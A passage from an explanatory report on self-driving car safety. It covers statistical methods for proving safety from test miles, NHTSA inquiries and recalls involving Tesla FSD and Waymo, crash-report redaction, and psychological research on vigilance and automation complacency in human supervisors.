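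Both are right, but about different decisions. For supervised driving on American roads, the record is now long enough, since 8.2 billion miles would include about 89 deaths at the 2013 rate. The remaining difficulty is counting deaths properly and finding comparable human driving. For unsupervised driving, the old estimates still apply. Even if Robotaxi's nearly 2 million unsupervised miles included no deaths, they would only put an upper limit on the death rate of one per 670,000 miles, and the billions of supervised miles can't substitute for more unsupervised ones.

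It takes far fewer miles to compare a system's crash rate with that of human drivers than to compare death rates. When the RAND report appeared, Peter Bishop noted that about a million miles would be enough to show a crash rate no worse than that of human drivers. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, added that the miles must be driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as the human drivers' miles. A low crash rate does not guarantee a low death rate, since a system could prevent many parking bumps and still fail to detect a stationary lorry when travelling at 70 mph.

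### When the software, roads or drivers change

All of these calculations assume that the future resembles the past. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide to building safety arguments, says that testing supports a reliability claim only if it used the same version of the software. Under this strict rule, every update resets the count to zero. The American fleet could still rebuild a useful record within weeks. The Dutch fleet, at its average pace in the spring of 2026, would need more than three years to drive 275 million miles, and Tesla would have replaced the software many times by then.

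A company that has released 20 good updates has shown some skill at it, so its record deserves some credit, but only a limited amount. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), again for an observer who starts with no opinion. After 20 good updates, that leaves about one chance in 22 that the next is not good. They also point out that the harm from a bad fix has no upper bound, however good the record was before it.

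The same software on the same roads will have a different failure rate in winter, when rain, darkness and glare are more common. Drivers also change. The Dutch record covers people in their first ten weeks with a new system, when they may watch more closely than they will after two years without incident.

### Adding what was known beforehand

Kalra and Paddock's method uses only the miles driven. Bayesian statistics also uses what the assessor had reason to believe before the driving began, known as the prior, and updates it as the miles accumulate. A prior chosen for convenience can make the result too optimistic. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore ask the assessor for only a partial belief, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is 100 times safer than a human driver". Their method then calculates from the least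 favourable prior that fits this belief.

In the worst case, an assessor gives the remaining 10% probability to the car being just slightly worse than a human driver. The odds that the car is good enough are 9 to 1 before any driving, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Clean miles have to multiply the odds by only 2.1, which takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence has odds of 1 to 9, so clean miles have to multiply them by 171, which takes 476 million miles.

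So in the favourable case, most of the confidence existed before any road testing. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from a simple safety subsystem, separate from the neural network, that engineers can verify by conventional means. Automatic emergency braking might provide a little of this confidence for a Tesla, but it can't cover the whole driving task. Deaths also change the result drastically. Showing a death rate 20% below the human rate after 43 deaths takes 79 billion miles by the conservative method and 5 billion by Kalra and Paddock's.

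A small doubt about the prior can affect the estimated failure probability more than the prior does. In a talk, Strigini (2025) considered a system with a claimed failure probability of one in 10 million per mission, and supposed a 10% chance that the claim was wrong and the true figure was one in 100. The average is about one in 1,000, nearly all of it due to that 10% chance. Long operation without surprises gradually reduces the doubt.

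### Carrying confidence from one version to the next

Zhao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to updates. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver, given the strong prior above. The company replaces it with version B, which it believes to be no worse. How many new miles version B needs depends on how sure that belief is:

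| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With a doubt of 1%, the Dutch fleet would need about 12 weeks of driving at its spring 2026 pace, nearly as long as Tesla took to go from version 14.3.7 to 15.0.3. With a doubt of 20%, it would need two years. That is more driving than the 69 million miles version A needed with no earlier record, because the assessor had a direct and strong belief about A but knows B only through a comparison with A. An extremely long clean record for A can even weaken the case for B, since it leaves open the possibility that A was exceptionally safe and B is not.

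In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) kept the software fixed and changed the season from winter to summer. Given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace only about 120 summer ones. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving hardly helped.

Another approach is to accept modest confidence at first and limit how many people are exposed. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose rolling out a new system in stages, with safe operation at each stage justifying the next. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no prior opinion can expect a 90% chance of no failures in the next stage only if that stage is at most a ninth as long as the failure-free record so far.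 After 24 million km, that is 2.7 million km, or about a week of Dutch driving. A good prior would permit faster growth. RDW's monthly reporting requirement fits a staged approach, but sales and downloads determined how fast the number of cars grew, not a calculation of this kind.

These methods also need detailed records. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides whether a car should intervene in an emergency. Such software can fail by braking unnecessarily or by not braking when it should. They show that if the log records failures but not which kind each was, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic. A statement of "no relevant incidents" gives even less detail than such a log.

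### Near misses and accelerated simulation

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so they give precise figures sooner. In the Netherlands, Tesla reported 14.9 times fewer emergency braking events and 8 times fewer hard swerves with the system on than in manual driving. Drawing conclusions about crashes from these figures requires assuming that the ratio of near misses to crashes is the same for both kinds of driving. It may differ, because a car that runs a red light without detecting it does not brake or swerve. EVWire similarly says that these measures track smoothness, not collisions.

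Tesla's own Dutch figures suggest that near misses exaggerate the benefit, though the numbers are small and the roads may not match. Tesla's claim of 3.5 times fewer collisions implies that manual driving would have produced about ten over the same distance, compared with three under the system. If collisions had fallen as steeply as emergency braking, the expected number would have been 0.7, and the chance of three or more would have been only about 3%.

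Counts of driver takeovers have a related flaw, because they can fall either when the car improves or when the driver stops checking. Zhao and colleagues consider the trend in takeovers useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes combining near misses, tests and field data separately for each kind of situation, which would at least prevent a million easy motorway miles from hiding a weakness at railway crossings. This method still requires enough evidence for each situation, and there is least evidence for the rare ones.

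In a simulation technique called importance sampling, engineers make a dangerous event much more frequent than it is in real traffic, then give each resulting crash proportionally less weight. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a bus once per million miles in reality and once per 100 miles in the simulator, each simulated crash counts as one ten-thousandth of a crash. A few thousand simulated miles can then provide as much evidence about such crashes as many millions of miles at the real frequency.

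A crash rate estimated by simulation is only as accurate as the real-world frequency put into it. If pedestrians step out three times as often as the engineers believed, the true crash rate from that cause is three times their estimate. The simulated traffic also has to be realistic, and the estimate leaves out crashes from any situation the simulator never generates, however often that situation causes deaths on the road.

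## Faults found in self-driving cars on public roads

On public roads, self-driving cars eventually encounter situations that simulators leave out. In the United States, the resulting failures may come to the attention of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. NHTSA does not approve driving software before it goes on sale, but it looks for defects afterwards and can press the maker to recall the cars. A recall for a software defect normally means an over-the-air update, so the owner does not have to take the car in for repair.

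An inquiry begins with complaints from owners, news coverage of crashes, and reports from carmakers. A federal rule called the Standing General Order requires carmakers to report crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. If the reports form a pattern, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, which it can upgrade to an engineering analysis with deeper technical tests. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, after which NHTSA either closes the case or pushes for a recall.

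For each inquiry, NHTSA gives the number of cars that have the system, including those that have not malfunctioned. This number is often in the millions.

### When the cameras cannot see

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD in poor visibility struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began work on a software change the next day. NHTSA opened an inquiry that October, when it knew of four crashes involving FSD in poor visibility. By March 2026, it knew of nine, with one death and one injury, and had upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis. The number of cars under investigation rose from 2.4 million to 3.2 million, partly because the inquiry now included newer model years.

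According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021, which left FSD dependent on cameras. To compensate, the company added software meant to recognise when the cameras have a poor view and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one the car lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

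A camera blinded by low sun is a functional insufficiency. The driver of a supervised car can compensate for it if they know about it, so the missing warning is the more serious failure. At 65 mph a car covers 95 feet a second, so a warning in the last second is nearly useless. Drivers can see glare and dust, but they can't see how badly these affect the cameras. The same sun may also be in their eyes, making it harder to take over when they need to.

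Tesla's remedy looks partial at best. The company began an update in June 2024 that, by its own analysis, might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. When NHTSA upgraded the inquiry, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it, and its concerns covered both the original and the updated software. Tesla has also announced direct photon counting, in which the network uses the camera sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. The company said in April 2025 that this eliminates the effect of glare.

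NHTSA set out to check that in July 2026 with a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asks which cars and software versions use photon counting and whether it would have helped in each known crash. It also asks how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view and the driver getting a warning. It requests everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it thinks bears on what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. NHTSA is also reviewing six more recent crashes.

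NHTSA had not announced a recall or the closure of its analysis by early December 2026. If the analysis takes the usual time, it could run until September 2027.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into cars that broke traffic laws with FSD on. It covers 2.9 million vehicles and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) sorts most of the reports by what the car did. Some fall into more than one row.

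| Alleged behaviour | Owners' complaints | Carmaker's crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drove through a red light, or did not stay stopped for it | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered opposing lanes or tried to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turn-only lane, or turned from a lane for through traffic | 6 | 4 | 1 |

In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car stopped completely and then drove into the junction while the light was still red. This fault is hard to supervise because a driver who has watched the car stop has good reason to think it has detected the light, and may not have a foot near the brake when it sets off again. Some of the lane changes into oncoming traffic also gave the driver little warning.

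NHTSA accepts that the driver is responsible at all times, but it wants to establish whether some manoeuvres come too unexpectedly for supervision to work. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01*, a letter from December 2025, the agency tells Tesla to assess for every crash whether an attentive driver could have intervened, and to supply a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The number of complaints had by then risen from 44 to 62. The letter also covers railway crossings, where a driver using version 14.3.7 reported a near miss with a train.

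Several of the red-light incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, which is consistent with a software fault. NHTSA says Tesla has since taken action at that junction but does not specify what it did. If Tesla only corrected its map of Joppa, the cars may still make the same error at similar signals elsewhere, whereas retraining the network should fix the problem at other junctions too.

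Before this inquiry, Tesla had recalled cars because their software could break traffic rules. In early 2022 it recalled 53,822 cars because FSD Beta could roll slowly through stop signs. Tesla had designed it to do so, so the recall reversed a bad decision rather than fixing a bug. In February 2023 it recalled 362,758 cars because the system could go straight through a junction from a turn-only lane, pass stop signs without fully stopping, enter junctions on a yellow light without enough caution, or respond poorly to changes in the speed limit. Tesla addressed both recalls with software updates.

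Owners could not rely on the 2023 recall to permanently stop cars from going straight from turn-only lanes, because the behaviour appears again in the 2025 reports. Tesla had replaced much of the driving software with a neural network in the meantime, so a new fault may be causing the same behaviour.

The inquiry has moved slowly. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) reports that in January Tesla still had 8,313 records to read by hand, at about 300 a day, because a keyword search for traffic violations had returned mostly irrelevant items. Tesla expected to analyse the relevant incidents at ten a week. At that pace, the 80 complaints and reports NHTSA already held would take eight weeks, and any incidents Tesla found in its own files would add to that. Fourteen months after it opened, the inquiry was still a preliminary evaluation, with no announced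 upgrade, recall or closure.

In a smaller case, a petitioner alleged in September 2026 that Tesla's unsupervised taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and supplied three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports, no crashes and about 1,000 vehicles. The agency began reviewing the petition in October to decide whether to investigate, and had not announced a decision by early December.

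### Faults that arrived with an update

The clearest example of an update that made Teslas worse is version 10.3 of FSD Beta, which the company released to volunteer testers in October 2021. A communication error between two chips in the car's computer made some cars misjudge the speed of nearby vehicles and give false collision warnings, and some braked hard for no reason. Owners complained within hours. Tesla withdrew the version and sent out a corrected one about a day later. It recalled 11,704 cars but knew of no crashes caused by the fault.

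This was a coding fault in conventional software, and the repair worked. It was quick because the fault was frequent and obvious, the kind Adams recommended fixing first.

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no trouble with school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. After that, a car waiting behind a school bus with flashing red lights could register as blocking the bus and drive past it. Neither the feature nor the new prediction method was dangerous by itself, and engineers checking the new method alone might have found it to be an improvement.

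Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September and identified the first known event on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October and installed a repair in all the cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the legally required defect report, lists 3,067 cars, 12 traffic citations and no collisions. All 12 citations date from 14 November or earlier, but the school district in Austin, Texas, kept recording violations after the update, so the repair seems incomplete.

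The fault could have killed a child on the first day, and it lasted two months. That is short for a software fault, but long enough for a fleet of 3,000 cars to pass many school buses.

### Teslas that stopped on the freeway

At about 9.25 p.m. on 6 October 2025, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stationary in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. A lorry tried to avoid it but clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry. The Tesla's driver, a 43-year-old man, died. The highway patrol could not explain why the car had stopped. On 31 October, just after 3 a.m., another 2020 Model 3 was stationary on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. A pickup truck hit it from behind, and its driver died too.

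Neither crash was publicly linked to driver assistance until Electrek compared news reports with the crash reports that Tesla files under the Standing General Order. Tesla redacts most of each public copy but leaves the month, city, model and time, which allowed Electrek to match the reports to the crashes. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* reports that Tesla listed driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" in the Florida crash and the car's speed as 0 mph. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Arizona filing lists the same status and speed.

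In both filings, Tesla redacted the description of the crash, the software version, and whether the system was meant to work on that road. Without the version, outsiders can't tell whether the car was running FSD (Supervised) or Autopilot, so they can't yet count these deaths against either product.

The cause is equally uncertain. Electrek suspects phantom braking, a long-standing problem in Teslas in which the car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. It also mentions that the driver may have fallen ill while the system was controlling the car. This explanation deserves more weight than it usually gets, because Tesla's systems are designed to slow the car to a stop when the driver ignores repeated warnings. If the driver was unconscious, the data would show the same thing, with the assistance on and the speed at zero. The software would then have worked as intended, and the fault would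 lie in a design that can leave a car stopped in a 65 mph lane at night.

Tesla's own logs would probably settle the matter. NHTSA has not announced an inquiry into these two crashes in particular.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but it filed at least six software recalls between May 2025 and November 2026. Each recall covered every car in the fleet that could be affected.

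| Filed | What the cars did | Cars | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit chains, gates and similar barriers | 1,212 | Update, complete by December 2024 |
| December 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Update in November 2025 |
| May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive; permanent fix in development |
| July 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Update in June 2026 |
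| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving; permanent fix in development |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand | 4,488 | Update before the filing |

The collisions with barriers show that an ordinary fault can take a long time to fix. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists seven between December 2022 and April 2024, and nine more up to December 2024, none of which hurt anyone. The cars either detected the barrier wrongly or responded to it wrongly. Waymo was already working on the problem when NHTSA opened an inquiry in May 2024. That December, Waymo finished installing an update that "significantly reduced" such collisions. It issued the recall five months later to satisfy reporting rules, so a recall's date is a poor guide to when cars on the road had the fault.

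The freeway fault has been much harder to remove. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned roadworks. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to cars not recognising the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding another hazard. Waymo again restricted freeway driving, began installing new software on 16 June and resumed freeway trips on 25 June.

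That repair also failed, and there were eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo released another update on 6 November, and that three cars drove into lanes workers had coned off three days later. The next day, a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were holding back traffic. California then barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo withdrew from freeways across the country. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company still had no remedy on 30 November.

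The company has good crash figures but has still needed many attempts to fix these faults, partly because several of them concern the car's decisions, which more sensors would not change. The car on the flooded road detected the water and slowed down, then carried on. The cars at school buses had detected the bus. In some of the freeway incidents, the software put avoiding a hazard ahead of the rule against driving among workers. Roadworks also vary so much that a car can handle ten layouts correctly and fail on the next.

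Waymo can restrict where its cars drive more easily than Tesla can, because it owns them. On 20 April 2026, the day one of its cars drove into floodwater with nobody aboard, Waymo limited where and when the whole fleet could drive, which its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes as an interim remedy. Such a limit removes the danger without anyone having to understand the fault. Tesla could in principle disable FSD in low sun or on certain roads, but each restriction would take away part of what its customers paid for, a system that drives almost anywhere.

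A driver in the seat would have caught many of Waymo's mistakes. Most people would stop for a school bus or a flooded road and would see a line of cones well in advance. But supervision hides faults as well as preventing the crashes they would cause. If these cars had been supervised, the driver would have braked, the trip would have continued, and quite possibly nobody would have filed a report.

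### What redaction and under-reporting hide

By Electrek's count, Tesla applies the same redactions to 99.9% of its crash reports, saying the contents are confidential business information. NHTSA receives the full versions and can investigate, but the public cannot see the facts that matter most for judging a fault, which are what product was driving, what version it was running and what happened. Without the version, an outsider cannot check whether a fault stopped after the update meant to fix it.

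Whether a crash points to a software fault can depend on which Tesla product was engaged. In July 2025, a Model 3 ran a stop sign in New Jersey and killed Stephen Field, aged 82, who was turning left in another car. Electrek matched the crash to Tesla data showing that driver assistance was engaged. If the system was FSD, the software failed at one of its basic tasks. If it was basic Autopilot, which follows a lane but does not stop for signs, the software may have worked as designed while the driver expected more of it or was not looking. By November 2026, the same investigation had matched three more fatal crashes, according to *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026).

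Europe offers no better view. RDW has sealed its own safety review of the system at Tesla's request, as Popa reports.

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD on, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period it studied. The seven-month delay after the pedestrian's death in 2023 is a related problem. According to ABC7 News' *Federal probe of Tesla self-driving system after reports of crashes*, the agency opened a separate inquiry in August 2025 into why Tesla had apparently not reported crashes promptly. That inquiry was still open in March 2026.

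Reports can also overstate the software's role, because a system that was on did not necessarily cause the crash. On 19 June 2026, a Model 3 with FSD engaged left a street in Katy, Texas, and drove into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recovered the car's data and reported in its preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), that the driver had manually overridden the system. The driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. If a redacted filing left out the override, the same crash could look like a software fault.

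Drivers' complaints also need caution, because they can justify looking for a defect but can't establish one. *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reports that NHTSA refused a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas over sudden acceleration because it found no evidence that the alleged electronic flaw caused the incidents it reviewed.

### Why a count of faults does not measure risk

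If all 58 reports in the traffic-law inquiry came from 2025, when Tesla owners drove 4.25 billion miles with the system, there was one report per 73 million miles. Violations are more frequent than that, because most drivers whose car starts to run a red light will brake and drive on without reporting it to a federal agency. The true rate would be one violation per 73,000 miles if one in a thousand were reported, or one per 730,000 miles if one in a hundred were. Nobody outside Tesla knows what share is reported.

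Recalls are also an unreliable way to compare companies. Waymo's cars have no driver to correct them, so passengers, police and road workers see the mistakes, and the company's filings explain them in some detail. A company that looks hard for faults and reports them promptly will appear worse than one that does neither. Recalls also don't measure harm. Waymo's barrier fault led to 16 collisions and no injuries, whereas the nine crashes in Tesla's visibility inquiry include a death.

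Estimating the risk from faults requires mileage data, among other things. In a July 2026 letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by FSD, Autopilot and manual driving. With those figures and a complete list of crashes, the agency could calculate a crash rate per mile for each mode.

Even that rate would be an average over all conditions, whereas the visibility crashes happened in glare, fog and dust. If those conditions affect 2% of the miles, and all of these crashes occur in that 2%, then the risk from this fault is 50 times its average there and zero everywhere else. A driver who commutes west at sunset therefore faces a much higher risk than the fleet average.

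## Why people stop watching machines that nearly always work

A driver who knows that low sun blinds the cameras can pay more attention at sunset. Most dangerous failures come with no such cue, so the driver has to keep watching through many hours when the car does everything right. Psychologists have studied this kind of task since the Second World War, first with radar operators and later with pilots, plant operators and baggage screeners.

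### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why radar operators missed targets during long watches. He built a test in which a pointer moved round a blank dial in small, regular steps and occasionally took a double step. Observers watched for two hours and had to report every double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline in accuracy the vigilance decrement.

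Other laboratories also found that detection declines over a session. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three of them, in tests with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%, so misses rose from 15% to 25%. In the other two, detection started at around 70% and ended slightly above 50%. If a driver's attention followed the first curve, the same car would crash two-thirds more often at the end of the session than at the start.

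Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment, Jenkins gave observers a 30-second pause every five minutes, which also reduced the decline markedly. Attention seems to recover quickly once something interrupts the task, but willpower alone does not sustain it.

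What exactly declines is still in dispute. Many researchers use signal detection theory, which treats the observer as receiving noisy evidence and reporting a signal when the evidence passes a threshold, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence with and without a signal, in standard deviations. An observer with a d′ of 2 and a criterion halfway between the two averages detects 84% of signals. That figure can fall to about 50% in several ways:

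| What changes | Signals detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 84% | 16% |
| Sensitivity halves | 50% | 16% |
| The observer demands stronger evidence | 50% | 2% |
| The observer stops attending 40% of the time | 50% | 10% |

False alarms should therefore reveal the cause, but most observers make so few that the number can't fall much further. Thomson and colleagues argued in 2016 that a stricter criterion can then look like a loss of sensitivity. They asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals and added words for other animals as lures, which produced more false alarms. When they analysed only the targets and lures, the criterion still became stricter over time but sensitivity did not fall. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani used a different method and found evidence of a stricter criterion, a loss of sensitivity and lapses of attention. In 2022, other researchers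 applied that method to a larger data set and found lapses of attention where a loss of sensitivity had appeared before.

For a driver, the main concerns are probably lapses of attention and a stricter criterion, meaning that the driver needs stronger evidence before responding, since a car running a red light is obvious to anyone who is looking. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 studies suggests that the criterion rises because people first overestimate how often signals occur, then respond less often until their response rate matches the signal rate. A new owner who brakes whenever the car hesitates may likewise learn, over a hundred uneventful trips, to let it carry on.

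Driving differs from the laboratory task in two ways. Road scenes change constantly, which should make them easier to watch than a blank dial, but the signals are far rarer. A car that fails dangerously once in 50,000 miles gives its driver one signal in about 1,250 hours at 40 mph, compared with 30 an hour in those experiments.

### The job that automation leaves behind

Designers often automate a process because they consider its human operator unreliable. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers then leave the operator the tasks they could not automate. In practice, the operator watches the machine and takes over when it fails. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft.

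Citing Mackworth, she called this kind of watching "humanly impossible" for more than about half an hour. That is an overstatement, since observers in the experiments above still detected more than half the signals after an hour or more. Her claim that operators will not monitor a machine effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time holds up better. She also doubted that managers could force people to pay attention. Plants made operators write down instrument readings at intervals, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

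Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge the machine. A computer can weigh more information than a person, and faster, so nobody can check in real time that its decisions are correct. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A driver whose car slows on an open road has the same problem, because the car may have detected a hazard the driver missed or may be braking for no reason. Bainbridge argued that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow. People can't follow either the method or the speed of a neural network that turns millions of pixels into a path.

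Automation can hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Taking over is also difficult. An experienced plant operator changes a setting with few actions and moves the process smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Physical skills fade without use, particularly the sense of how much to do and when, so an expert who has only been monitoring may respond like a beginner. A takeover also usually means that something unusual is happening, which calls for more skill than normal.

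Operators also need to know what has just been happening. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A driver who looks up from a phone has an advantage over a plant operator reading dials, because the driver can see the road at once, but the driver doesn't know about the motorcyclist who moved into the blind spot five seconds earlier.

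Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on skills their operators had learned by running the process by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills. Nearly everyone who supervises a car today learned to drive by hand, so they may get better results than a generation that has hardly driven. Her suggested remedy, a short period of manual control in every shift, is easier to apply in a car than in a refinery. She also thought that operators of the most successful automated systems might need the most training, because they get so little practice in dealing with trouble.

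For cars, what matters most is how quickly a failure develops. Bainbridge accepted manual shutdown where a process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning. Without one, she wrote, "the process should not be built if the costs of failure are unacceptable". Many driving failures develop that quickly, so applying her rule to supervised cars depends on how much harm counts as unacceptable. People already accept a considerable number of deaths from ordinary driving.

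Her paper is an argument with few measurements of its own. It left open how much worse people become at catching failures, and under what conditions.

### When another task competes for attention

The first experimental evidence came ten years later. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people operate a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine caught was constant for some participants, either low or high, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

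After about 20 minutes, the people whose automated routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures. People seem to learn that they can leave a consistent machine alone, whereas periods of poor performance keep drawing their attention back. Psychologists call this reduced checking "automation complacency."

Participants who only had to monitor the machine detected failures very efficiently, however reliable it was. This counts against the idea that people cannot watch a reliable machine. It suggests that a driver who does nothing but watch the road might do well, at least for half an hour. But drivers also attend to other things, including phones, passengers and their own thoughts.

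The failures in that experiment were still frequent by the standards of a good car. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman used only one failure in a 30-minute session. People who also had to steer and manage fuel were worse at noticing that failure than at noticing malfunctions when they ran the system themselves. More of them caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. A group with a simple vigilance task showed the same decline, but people who only monitored the complex display did equally well early and late. A reasonably complex display may therefore protect attention, which is mildly encouraging for drivers.

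Drawing on results like these, Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) by where attention goes. People have several tasks and limited attention, so they shift it from the task the machine handles well to those that need them. A hard-working, conscientious operator can be complacent in this sense, failing to notice a fault because they were doing another part of the job properly.

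Parasuraman and Manzey linked this to automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid's advice instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, such as doing nothing because no alarm sounded, and errors of commission, such as following a wrong instruction. A driver who assumes that the junction is clear because the car has started to move is making an error of commission.

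Their review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it. This fits the attention account, because an expert has seen the machine succeed more often than a beginner has, and ordinary practice mostly adds more successes. Instructions and training did not prevent automation bias either. An instruction to stay alert can change what a driver intends at the start of a trip, but an hour later the driver can still find something new on the phone and little new on the road.

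Practice that includes failures appears to work better than warnings alone. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained people to use an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated plant. The aid gave some participants wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen its mistakes later checked more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis, though still not all of it. So an owner who has once had to brake for a red light that the car ignored may supervise better than one who has only read a warning in the manual.

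### Rare targets are easier to miss

Fewer failures also give the driver less reason to expect one. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 how strongly this affects people who search images for a target, much as baggage screeners do. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer targets by analysing millions of searches from a mobile game about airport screening. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but their detection rate was only 27% for 30 items that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

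In these measurements, inattention cancels out a fall in frequency, as it could in a supervised car. An item that appears in 1% of bags and is missed 8% of the time gets through in 8 bags out of 10,000. One that appears in 0.15% of bags and is missed 73% of the time gets through in 11. The second item is almost seven times rarer, yet it gets past the player slightly more often. The comparison is rough because it applies group averages to items at the edge of each group. A still rarer item would get through less often.

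The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists, airport security officers, and drivers, who are more likely to miss road hazards when the hazards are rare. The effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including slower responses and two searchers working together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though this also increased false alarms.

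Higher stakes make people somewhat better at noticing rare events. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned larger rewards than other targets. But where reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect. Fear of a crash should therefore make drivers more watchful than these volunteers, though it may not fully offset the effect of the car failing so rarely.

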